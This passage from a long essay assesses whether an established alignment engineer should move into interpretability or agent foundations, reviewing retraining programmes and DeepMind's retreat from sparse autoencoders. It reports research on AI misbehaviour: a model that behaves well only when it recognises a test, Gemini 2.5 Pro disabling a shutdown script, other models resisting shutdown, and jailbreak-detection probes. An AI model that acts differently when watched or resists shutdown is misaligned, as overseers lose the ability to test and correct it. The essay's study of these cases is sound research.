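Wentworth blamed the shortage of skill on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Several people disputed his facts. A commenter writing from MATS's perspective replied that only about 20 percent of its fellows over roughly four programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked behind five other sources of applicants, including personal recommendations and posts on X. A later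 review of Wentworth's post also lists the technical background of MATS fellows among his errors. But this correction doesn't show that many fellows have the skill he wants. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, an older post, postdocs of all kinds made up about 10 percent of fellows.

The same reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve. Suppose our researcher has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem worth 100 units and a 30 percent chance of solving one worth 10. The easier problem has three times the expected value. Wentworth would probably accept the arithmetic but dispute the value assigned to the easier problem. He thinks prosaic alignment makes no progress on the hard problems, directly or indirectly, because its results will stop being relevant once AI systems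 change in other ways. He and the reviewer disagree about the relative value of the problems, and a physicist's skill wouldn't settle that.

Leo Gao, another commenter, replies with an example from the history of AI. Some language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real understanding, a position that became much harder to defend as the networks improved. Gao adds that many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that it was unclear at the time whether a model that wrote amusing articles about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence. Interpretability might be in a similar position. The example is a good reason not to dismiss work because it looks easy, but we can't use it to predict which easy-looking work will matter.

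Persisting with a hard problem is also risky. Another commenter points out that theorists disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are. Christiano, for example, wrote a list of 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of MIRI's researchers. Since the theorists' lists of hard parts differ, most of them must be partly wrong, and someone who persists may spend ten years on a problem that doesn't matter. The commenter guesses that persisting with the wrong problems has harmed alignment research about as much as the streetlight effect has.

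One commenter was highly sceptical that physicists would do any better, having organised a symposium on an alignment problem for medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from one of France's most selective schools. The participants who later did well in the field were motivated, reasoned carefully and were willing to share their work, but they weren't the ones with the best marks. However, Wentworth's claim is about people with years of technical knowledge, which these students hadn't had time to acquire. Another commenter asked whether he had checked that physics postdocs make progress on the core problems, or whether they just spend longer looking at them without getting anywhere.

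Some readers thought he had picked the wrong quality, and that early work on a new subject depends instead on noticing one's own confusion and tolerating it for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity. Engineers are not obviously worse at this than physicists, but our researcher's habits may not suit it, since she is used to getting results within a week.

Nobody in this argument has data on how engineers and physicists compare when they work on the same alignment problem. Wentworth and his critics are all going by the people they have met. His claim about mathematics is the most plausible, because agent foundations uses a lot of it and the interpretability mentors at MATS also seem to have favoured applicants who were good at it. The claim that years of study are necessary is harder to accept now that an AI system can explain an unfamiliar field and do much of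 the proving. An engineer would still need to know enough to recognise when a tool from that field fits her problem.

### People who have changed direction

Tan moved in the opposite direction from the one our researcher is considering. When he wrote his post in December 2024, he had spent six months trying to make progress in mechanistic interpretability. He had built a tool for displaying circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, then worked with a colleague to extend the method in a MATS training programme. He saw some promising signs, but mainly concluded that existing autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits.

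He attributes his lack of progress to too little mentorship and collaboration, poor self-management, mediocre research taste and, above all, weak motivation. He wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and found it hard to care about making calculations with large matrices slightly easier to interpret. He doesn't mention poor engineering. If his account is accurate, an excellent engineer in his position could have made just as little progress in those six months.

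In a comment below the post, Tan doubted that interpretability had given him skills he could use elsewhere. He wasn't sure it had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, and it hadn't taught him much about designing large experiments or writing fast research code. He had learned to avoid fooling himself, to improvise, and to get to a first graph quickly. He valued these but didn't consider them concrete skills. DeepMind's interpretability team, which also turned to more practical work, was more confident that its skills had carried over.

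This is one person's impression of what interpretability teaches, not of what it requires. But people usually get better at whatever they do every day, so if Tan learned little about training models, his projects probably didn't involve much of it. Our researcher would make little use of her best skill in projects like his, but she would use it all the time at a company that trains autoencoders on its largest models. How much of her skill transfers may therefore depend as much on her employer as on her agenda.

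Tan also warns that interpretability researchers tend to choose topics that interest mainly each other. He claims that work on sparse autoencoders done outside a big laboratory is unlikely to interest anyone beyond the interpretability community, though it may still be valuable. If so, our researcher would replace one set of agenda-specific skills with another. After two years she might find it harder to return to fine-tuning, because her old skills would be out of date and her new ones of little use there.

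Tan's next work suggests an easier way in for her. He joined Owain Evans, whose research he admired for revealing something general about how language models think. One of Evans's results is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements that A is B often fails to infer that B is A. Researchers test for it by fine-tuning a model on facts stated in one order and then asking about them in the other. Tan called this approach "prosaic interpretability". When a commenter objected that most of it isn't about a model's internals, Tan agreed that "model internals" had been the wrong description but still thought it counted as interpretability.

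This research tries to explain AI cognition, but it uses the methods of prosaic alignment. Our researcher could start right away with the tools she has. She would have to get better at choosing experiments that reveal something about how models reason, but she would be as fast as before at everything else. If she wants to leave fine-tuning because a model might hide its goals from any test she thinks of, this research won't remove that worry, because it relies on behavioural tests.

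People who have gone from prosaic alignment to the study of AI cognition are harder to find. The clearest case is Christiano, who turned from aligning language models at OpenAI to "heuristic arguments", a mathematical approach to explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses respect for his earlier contributions but is very sceptical of the new direction, arguing that progress in deep learning has nearly always come from experiments rather than sophisticated theory.

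Our researcher can't infer much about her own chances from Christiano's example, because he had trained as a theoretical computer scientist before he worked on language models and was returning to something he already knew how to do. A better comparison would be an engineer who had not written a proof since university and who moved into interpretability or agent foundations in mid-career. Anthropic's advertisement suggests that its interpretability team will hire such engineers, but it doesn't show how well they did after they joined.

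## How have retraining programmes fared?

Several programmes help engineers move into studying AI cognition. ARENA, a course in London, teaches machine-learning engineering and interpretability through programming exercises. MATS gives each fellow a mentor and a research project. Other programmes recruit people from distant disciplines or try to start new lines of research. These include the PIBBSS fellowship from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), Iliad's courses for mathematicians, the AFFINE theory seminar, AI Safety Camp, and Refine, which ran only once, in 2022.

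| Programme | Length | Whom it looks for | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA (January 2026) | 4 or 5 weeks | Good programmers who are likely to work on AI safety | Accommodation and meals |
| MATS (summer 2026) | 12 weeks | People whom a mentor wants to supervise | $15,000, plus $12,000 for computing, housing, meals and travel |
| PIBBSS fellowship (winter 2026–27) | About 3 months | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from many fields | $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight |
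| Iliad Intensive (August 2026) | 3 weeks | Strong mathematicians | $5,000 for travel and housing |
| Iliad Fellowship (autumn 2026) | 3 months | People who can apply mathematics to alignment | $6,000 a month for travel and housing |

Our researcher's main cost in joining any of these programmes would be lost salary. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* puts the base salary of technical staff at private organisations at $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Twelve weeks at the lower figure come to about $46,000, so the MATS stipend would replace about a third of her pay, in addition to housing and meals.

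It is harder to find out what the organisers spend. According to a comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, $100,000 is four or five times the cost of adding one fellow to a MATS cohort, which implies $20,000 to $25,000 per fellow. That looks too low for summer 2026, when the stipend and computing budget MATS advertised already came to $27,000.

### A week of interpretability

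ARENA's seventh course ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026. After an optional week on the basics of neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then a week on a project of their own. In the interpretability week they reproduced results from well-known papers and learned to use standard tools such as sparse autoencoders.

About 370 people applied and 29 took part. Seven were current or recent doctoral students, and three already worked in AI safety research. ARENA says many were software engineers changing direction in mid-career. But only seven had worked as software engineers for a year or more, and nearly everyone was between their mid-twenties and early thirties, so few can have had as much to leave behind as our researcher.

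ARENA participants rated their own skill out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 3.7 to 7.0 for interpretability and from 4.2 to 8.7 for the narrower task of identifying circuits. ARENA concludes that the week turned beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to interpretability research.

The ratings measure participants' confidence, not their ability, which ARENA did not test at the end. Ratings rose by nearly the same amount in all three main subjects: 3.3 points for interpretability, 3.0 for reinforcement learning and 3.4 for evaluations. ARENA considers interpretability the hardest of the three, so one might have expected a smaller rise there. Perhaps people who have just finished a week on any subject tend to give themselves a 7 or an 8.

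Participants guessed that learning the interpretability material to the same standard on their own would have taken them 3.2 weeks. That estimate is more useful to our researcher, who already knows how to train models and write evaluations and would learn little from most of the course. ARENA's exercises are online, so she could work through the interpretability chapter in about a month of full-time study, perhaps less.

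Finishing ARENA's curriculum alone may be the hard part. TARA is a part-time course that teaches the material on Saturdays, and its participants studied for about three and a half hours outside those sessions in a typical week. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that participants put their chance of completing the curriculum independently at 42 percent on average, and nine of the 19 who answered said 30 percent or less. People who sign up for a weekly class may be unusually doubtful of their self-discipline. Still, a course like this would let our researcher keep her job and salary while she found out whether she liked the work.

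Enjoying interpretability matters, since Tan blamed his lack of progress in it mostly on weak motivation. Fifteen of ARENA's 29 participants named interpretability as their favourite part of the course. But exercises have known answers, and Tan became discouraged by research that had no known answers, so she might learn less about her motivation from a good week at ARENA than she would hope.

On the last day of ARENA's course, four participants were applying for particular jobs in technical AI safety, and one of them had that opportunity because of the course. Almost everyone else was applying for jobs or planning to. ARENA's report doesn't include later outcomes, such as how many participants found work or whether any of that work was in interpretability.

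### Ten weeks with a mentor

MATS is much bigger and has followed its graduates for longer. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, with a ten-week programme that paid $5,000 a month and provided $8,000 a month for computing.

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 people (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or the closely related field of AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

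The 78 percent of respondents amounts to 56 people, out of about 157 alumni. More than half of the alumni did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90 percent, if they had all stayed.

The true share is probably in the upper part of that range. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, and found that about 80 percent still worked in AI safety. MATS now gives the same figure for its own alumni. Clay didn't need anyone to answer a survey, but could only count people who listed the fellowship on their profiles, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it. Clay also judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and describes the result as a rough indication.

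In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining two such different answers may overstate the programme's effect. Thirty percent would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

A few alumni described harm. One had left a machine-learning engineering job and thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying, because the technical problems there were harder and the work at MATS was faster and higher-level. Another said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code, but would then have spent time on agent foundations later, so the total might have been about the same. The engineer's complaint is relevant to our researcher because if she spent three months at MATS and then went back to fine-tuning,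 she would have lost some of her engineering skill and missed whatever she would have learned at work.

### Four more months

Ten weeks is often too short to finish a research project, so MATS offers an extension of about four months. MATS reported that it accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024. Nearly all of them wanted to stay because they had only just built up momentum. About three-quarters later published their results in some form, so a project that reached publication typically took closer to six months than ten weeks.

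About five months after the extension, MATS contacted 18 of the 36. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, so many of those counted as successes had no employer either. Most had hoped to join a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so as planned.

Many of the fellows had worried that they weren't technically ready. The leading laboratories asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering experience, which few of them had. Our researcher has six, so she might find a job in interpretability more easily than they did, and the unemployment figure should worry her less than it would a new graduate. Eighteen people are also too few to say much about anyone's chances, and hiring has changed since 2024.

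In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a newer survey. The same unsigned MATS analysis that examined coding scores covers 106 of them and counts how they thought the programme had helped. They mentioned increased research or technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). According to the written summary, connections and credentials were more common answers than skill. The table supports this only if several categories are added together, and the same person may appear in all of them.

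Fewer than a third of the respondents named even the most common benefit, so the order at the top doesn't mean much. Which benefit matters also depends on the person. A newcomer to the field may most need a reference and a better résumé. Our researcher already has published work and colleagues who can recommend her, but she lacks skill in interpretability.

In the same survey, 22 of the 30 respondents from the winter 2024–25 cohort had published something since the programme, compared with 12 of the 33 from the summer 2025 cohort. The summer fellows had barely had time to finish their papers. If our researcher judged her move by her publications after a few months, she would probably judge it too harshly.

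### Bringing in outsiders

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship pairs people who already know how to do research in another field, such as neuroscience, biology or philosophy, with mentors in AI safety. In 2024 it brought 12 fellows together in London for three months.

At least seven of the projects listed in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* were about AI cognition. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied which sparse-autoencoder features tend to appear together. He found that features don't occur independently, although other researchers often assume they do. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of singular learning theory. One mentor described an interpretability project as a 70th-percentile paper for the field, which would be a very good result for three months'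 work by an outsider.

These are the best examples of experienced researchers entering the study of AI cognition through a programme, and they suggest that the pivot penalty needn't be crippling. But PIBBSS selected the people and chose which stories to highlight. Six of the eight mentors who rated how the projects turned out gave 7 out of 10 or more, but two gave less, even on that generous scale.

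The fellows also brought skills the new field could use. Liokumovich could contribute to learning theory because he was already a mathematician. Our researcher would bring engineering skills, so she could provide her own technical support for experiments, which PIBBSS lists among the things its fellows had needed more of. More recently, PIBBSS reported that more than 73 alumni had gone on to government, laboratories, universities and independent research, but it did not say how many went to each.

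Iliad began its taught course, the Intensive, in April 2026 and its mentored fellowship that June. The subjects range from learning theory to agent foundations, so Iliad covers more of what our researcher would need for the longer moves than the other programmes do. However, it selects applicants for mathematical strength, which it normally expects to come from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. If her mathematics has lapsed since university, she would have to revive it to get in. Three weeks of teaching also couldn't replace the years of technical study that Wentworth thinks the work requires.

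Nobody knows yet what Iliad's graduates will do. In the summer of 2026, while its first fellows were still finishing their projects, Iliad announced three extra fellowship cohorts for later that year, citing short timelines and the quality of its applicants. If advanced AI is only a few years away, waiting several years to see how the first cohort does would be a poor plan. But people who apply now have to rely on the programme's reputation and their own judgment.

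### Looking for new ideas

Some programmes aim to help participants find a new way to think about alignment, which makes success much harder to recognise. AFFINE brought 30 people together for a month in 2026 to talk about the foundations of the subject, mostly at whiteboards. The organisers told them nobody would judge them on what they produced. At first the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Eventually the organisers said outright that they didn't want experiments, or anything a person could make much progress on in a month.

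AFFINE's defence, which resembles Africa's argument, is that people should practise framing problems because models are already good at solving well-specified ones. A month later, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and its lasting effect on their productivity at 8. The organisers write that the numbers don't matter, which is reasonable because no one could know after a month whether a new idea was any good. For the same reason, nothing observed in that month could have shown that the seminar had failed.

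Refine, a three-month programme run by the AI safety company Conjecture, had the testable goal of producing researchers with radically new agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser, Adam Shimi, reports that none of the five participants achieved this. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a gap in the training and support available to new researchers, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

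All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. A satisfaction survey would have made it look like a complete success. ARENA's participants rated their enjoyment of the course 9.7 out of 10, and AFFINE's participants gave theirs a 9.1 when asked whether they would recommend it. Refine is a good reason not to treat such scores as evidence that a programme met its aims.

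Shimi blames the result on how he ran the programme. He advertised mainly to people who already followed effective altruism and related online communities, so the applicants were too similar to include a linguist or a sociologist. He thinks he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with working alone. He also thinks he should have begun by having participants find holes in existing accounts of alignment, along with a quick tour of current research, instead of mostly discussing his own ideas and commenting on theirs.

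Shimi may have been too hard on himself. If each participant had a one in ten chance of producing a radically new agenda, which seems generous, a group of five would produce none 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). So the result is only weak evidence about whether such a programme can work. He also came to doubt the goal, because he thought training people to find new directions left the hardest problem, working out what would solve alignment, to somebody else.

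His doubt could apply to our researcher if she is switching in the hope of having an original idea about AI cognition, since no course seems to have been shown to help with that. The programmes have more to offer if she wants to do good work on an existing interpretability agenda.

### Eight people out of 101

The most careful published estimate of how many people a programme moved into the field comes from Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp. The camp's organisers commissioned it while they were struggling to raise money. The camp puts volunteers into small teams, each with a research lead, to work on a project for several weeks. Its 2024 edition took 130 people across 26 projects, ranging from agent foundations to copyright litigation.

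Arb Research looked up 101 people who had attended three earlier camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project. Arb then removed those who had already done research in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, about 8 percent of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly redirected.

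From this and a small survey, Arb estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become safety researchers because of the camp. It assumed 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000. The camp's organisers quote a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, which pairs the lowest budget with the lowest success rate and the highest budget with the highest rate. The other two pairings give $6,000 and $60,000, so the full range is tenfold.

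Holton and Yagudin are unusually open about the weaknesses of their assessment. They disclose that both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, attended the camp. They also point out that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so even the eight might have entered the field without it.

We can't learn much about our researcher's case from this method, though, because it would have excluded her. Arb was trying to count new safety researchers, so it reasonably left out people with a background in AI. That also left out anyone who had used the camp to move from machine learning to agent foundations.

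### What would they have done anyway?

Comparing the people a programme only just accepted with those it only just turned down would be a better way to measure its effect. The two groups should be similar, so any large difference between them later probably comes from the programme. The larger programmes score or rank their applicants and could look up what most of them did next, but none seems to have published such a comparison. Clay calls a fellowship's effect on who enters the field the "Golden Egg" of the subject, and writes that several people who run fellowships would very much like to know it.

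Suppose MATS took the 30 lowest-ranked people it accepted and the 30 highest-ranked people it rejected, and checked a year and a half later how many were working in alignment. If it found 24 of the accepted applicants (80 percent) and 18 of the rejected ones (60 percent), the gap of 20 percentage points would be large. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 23 points either way, so the programme might have had no effect. With 90 people in each group, the margin would shrink to 13 points. MATS could get that many by combining the three cohorts it now runs in a year.

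The comparison would still describe only people near the cut-off. The strongest fellows might gain less, because they would have found good jobs anyway. They might instead gain much more, if the programme led one of them to start an important organisation. In the 2024 survey, one respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not exist without MATS. One such case could matter more than the average effect on everyone else.

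The comparison also couldn't show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. To find out, MATS would have to ask employers about their next-best candidates.

All the alumni figures so far mix the effect of a programme with the qualities of the people it selected. Even if 80 percent of MATS fellows end up in AI safety, people selected so strictly might have done so at nearly the same rate after a summer of reading instead. The unsigned analysis suggests treating the 2025 survey as an upper bound on what MATS achieved, because the most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

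### Who has switched agendas?

Even a perfect comparison of this kind wouldn't answer our researcher's question, because she already works on alignment. By MATS's measure, she would count as a success before the programme began, and she would still count as one if she went straight back to fine-tuning when it ended. Tan would also count as a success throughout, although he gave up the mechanistic interpretability he had worked on in a MATS programme.

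Nobody has published what share of any programme's graduates went on to study AI cognition, or how many were still doing so a year or two later. The 2024 MATS survey reports only that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue in research. Clay's dataset doesn't divide people by agenda, though somebody with access could probably do so by reading the alumni's later papers. The seven PIBBSS projects show what people did during one funded summer, and most of those fellows could go back to their old fields afterwards.

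No programme has reported separately on established machine-learning researchers. The programmes mostly train students, recent graduates and engineers who are new to alignment. These newcomers have more to learn than our researcher, but they give up less by switching and don't have to compare their new work with something they were already good at. I expect her to learn interpretability faster than they did but gain less from it overall.

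Outside AI, the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and the natural sciences, runs a fellowship for established researchers who want to move into a new discipline. *Applications Open for Next Class of Pivot Fellows* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a year of mentored training with salary support, plus a $50,000 research fund for each mentor. Fellows can then apply for up to $1.5 million in further funding over as many as five years. The first year alone is more than four times as long as MATS. The foundation evidently thought a summer would not be enough for scientists to change fields, though this doesn't prove that anyone needs a full year.

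Our researcher might need much less than a year to become useful in interpretability, where she would use many of the same tools. A move to agent foundations would be more like the changes that the Simons Foundation pays for. The only programmes that teach it last a few weeks to a few months, whereas the newcomers whom Xiang and colleagues followed had a whole doctorate to catch up.

She could improve on the published evidence by emailing MATS and PIBBSS, who know which of their alumni had been machine-learning researchers and could put her in touch with some of them. She should ask to speak to people who went back to their old work as well as people who stayed, because a programme is unlikely to suggest the ones who left unless she asks. She could ask them how long they took to produce something they considered as good as their earlier research, which is the figure she most needs and is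 missing from the surveys.

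## When does an institution's investment justify staying?

If our researcher stopped fine-tuning models, her employer would still have the software it wrote for that work, the computers that run it and a good deal of know-how. Only these assets could be a reason for the company to carry on. The money it spent is a sunk cost, just as her six years are, though her manager might tell her that the company has put too much into prosaic alignment to change direction now. The table is a rough guide to which of a team's assets another agenda could use.

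| What a team builds up | For mechanistic interpretability | For agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Code for training and running models | Useful | Seldom useful |
| Software for one method or one set of tests | Mostly useless | Useless |
| Computing power | Useful | Useful mainly for AI systems that look for proofs |
| Access to unreleased models and training records | Very useful | Seldom useful |
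| Trained staff | Mostly useful | Useful if they know the mathematics |
| Reputation with funders | Partly useful | Partly useful, if the funders care about theory |

AI agents now write so much code that a team could probably replace two years' worth of software in far less time, so the software may be worth much less than it cost. Computing power keeps its value better, but that is a weak reason to stay, because the company could give the same machines to its interpretability researchers tomorrow. Access to unreleased models comes with working at the company, so our researcher would keep it if she joined another team there but lose it if she moved to a university.

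### What DeepMind hoped for from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had to assess its assets after spending most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features. A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little by reading the numbers one at a time. An autoencoder learns its features without researchers specifying the concepts in advance.

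According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team hoped autoencoders would lead to a readable version of any activation, which would make much of interpretability far easier. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, and the method scaled to very large models. But the team thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether its hope was realistic, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

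*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a further reason to distrust those scores. On artificial data with known features, three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

DeepMind's team learned more by comparing autoencoders with other methods on a practical task (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025). The task was to detect requests for harmful help, including ones disguised with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Smith and colleagues expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to learn fewer accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

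Probes built on autoencoder features coped worse than ordinary probes with unfamiliar requests. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included jailbreaks they hadn't seen. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even an ordinary probe did worse when it used the autoencoders' reconstructed activations, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost information it needed.

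The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences, which may have kept the ordinary probe from relying on them, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could spot such problems about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers say they repeatedly found autoencoders promising until they tried hard to find a good simple alternative, and admit they had really wanted the autoencoders to win.

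Other groups got similarly poor results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer them. By then, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars had gone into interpretability. DeepMind's team cut back its research on autoencoders because the method didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. Nanda told Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he used to see a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" from mechanistic interpretability, but now saw a high chance of a "medium big deal".

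The team kept the autoencoders as a tool because they are good at finding things nobody thought to look for. In one project the team supervised, two researchers studying why models invent facts unexpectedly found features that were active when a model recognised a name. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer or say it didn't know.

It can make sense to keep using a tool that took a lot of effort to build while refusing to build another. Suppose training an autoencoder takes 100 units of effort, and each use then takes 1 unit and saves 3. A team without an autoencoder should train one only if it expects to use it more than 50 times, but a team that already has one should use it whenever it can, because the 100 units are already spent.

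### One pair of prompts

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted one set from the other to get a steering vector. When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

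The figure needs some caution because, if the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused bad actions that the model would never otherwise have taken. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened. The team also says that in 2024 it would have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier. They turned out to do no better than a vector from a single pair of prompts.

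Lindsey's team needed to know how to work with a model's internals and needed access to the model before release, but it didn't need a better autoencoder. DeepMind's team concluded that its skills were worth more than the method it had spent a year on, and began choosing problems that suited those skills. It asked what would help AGI go well, which of those things suited interpretability researchers, and which it could test on today's models. It thought these researchers were good at changing a model's internals, investigating strange behaviour in depth, testing rival explanations and finding hypotheses nobody had considered.

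For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut down the computer it was using before it could finish a set of maths problems. It sometimes did this even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown did, it always complied. But another group, Palisade, later found that some coding models occasionally resisted even with that clarification.

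The team solved this problem without looking at any activations. It's hard to see that as a comparative advantage of interpretability researchers, since our researcher also spends her days changing prompts and comparing the results. Google DeepMind concedes that a scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability, though it thinks this mindset is rarer among people who train the largest models. A list of the team's strengths also can't show what other people would give up to do the same work. Still, the team now does some of the same work as prosaic researchers, so our researcher might be able to join a team like this without changing her methods much.

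### Did DeepMind retreat from understanding?

The team acknowledges that it is giving up in a strictly technical sense, because it no longer aims to reverse-engineer a network completely. It thinks near-complete understanding is out of reach for now and unnecessary for making AGI go well. It would still like some researchers to pursue that goal, but not most.

Leo Gao replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving only his own opinion. He compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would show at once how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Understanding also matters because future AI may be very different from today's, and someone who knows why a method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

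Gao's best evidence is how much simpler explanations have become. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour in a small model. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one. The method Gao's team used also can't scale to the largest models by itself.

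Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, which he takes to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress. A more doubtful commenter on his post argued that AI systems contain so much of the world's detail that no human could hold a full explanation of one, and that if the aim is only a more reliable partial explanation, it isn't clear how this differs from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter defended ambitious work because a model may learn to hide any warning sign that developers keep selecting against. A deeper understanding might survive this, but the commenter had in mind ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

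*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), an essay adapted from a talk, argues for research with no practical aim. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, compares his field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. The craftsmen of Murano had learned to make flawless glass for art and then found that it made good spectacles. In 1609, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, through which he saw the moons of Jupiter. When a reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great scientific questions for years, Bau agreed and edited the essay.

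The story also suggests that an institution's most valuable asset may be a craft whose best use nobody has thought of yet. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any craft, and most never lead to anything like the telescope. It is a better argument for DeepMind's decision to keep its people than for continuing to improve autoencoder scores.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later review, broadly endorses the change but warns that the more a team optimises for a practical test, the less the test may reflect what the team wants. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". A team that compares its work with methods that need fewer resources may also drop work that taught it a lot about a model but came second on the chosen task. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*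 proposes judging an explanation instead by whether experts can use it to find a model's errors and automated tools can then fix them.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, Ngo worried that research meant to fix models would drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, replied that several practical methods, including monitoring a model's reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo had written that everyone seemed to have given up, but he later accepted that he should have said they had given up on the most fundamental parts of the problem.

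A long-standing critic of interpretability thanked Nanda for changing direction openly, because most people do it quietly. But the critic thought anyone could have foreseen the disappointment, and blamed the field for deferring too much to a few admired people. If that's right, their reputations kept money and talent in the method for longer than its results justified.

The team also responds to the suspicion that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google. It says it has a lot of autonomy, and that people outside the AGI companies, such as Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for much the same approach. An employee's assurance isn't strong evidence, since people can't always tell what has influenced them. Outsiders' agreement is stronger evidence because they don't depend on Google for their jobs, but Google's needs may still have made the argument easier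 for the team to accept. Some of the new work, such as cheap monitoring for misuse, would plainly help Google too, but that doesn't make it bad safety research.

### When the new work needs different people

MIRI's changes of direction have been more drastic. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and it turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. In 2017 it began a separate, engineering-heavy research programme to find a way to build AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine-learning methods.

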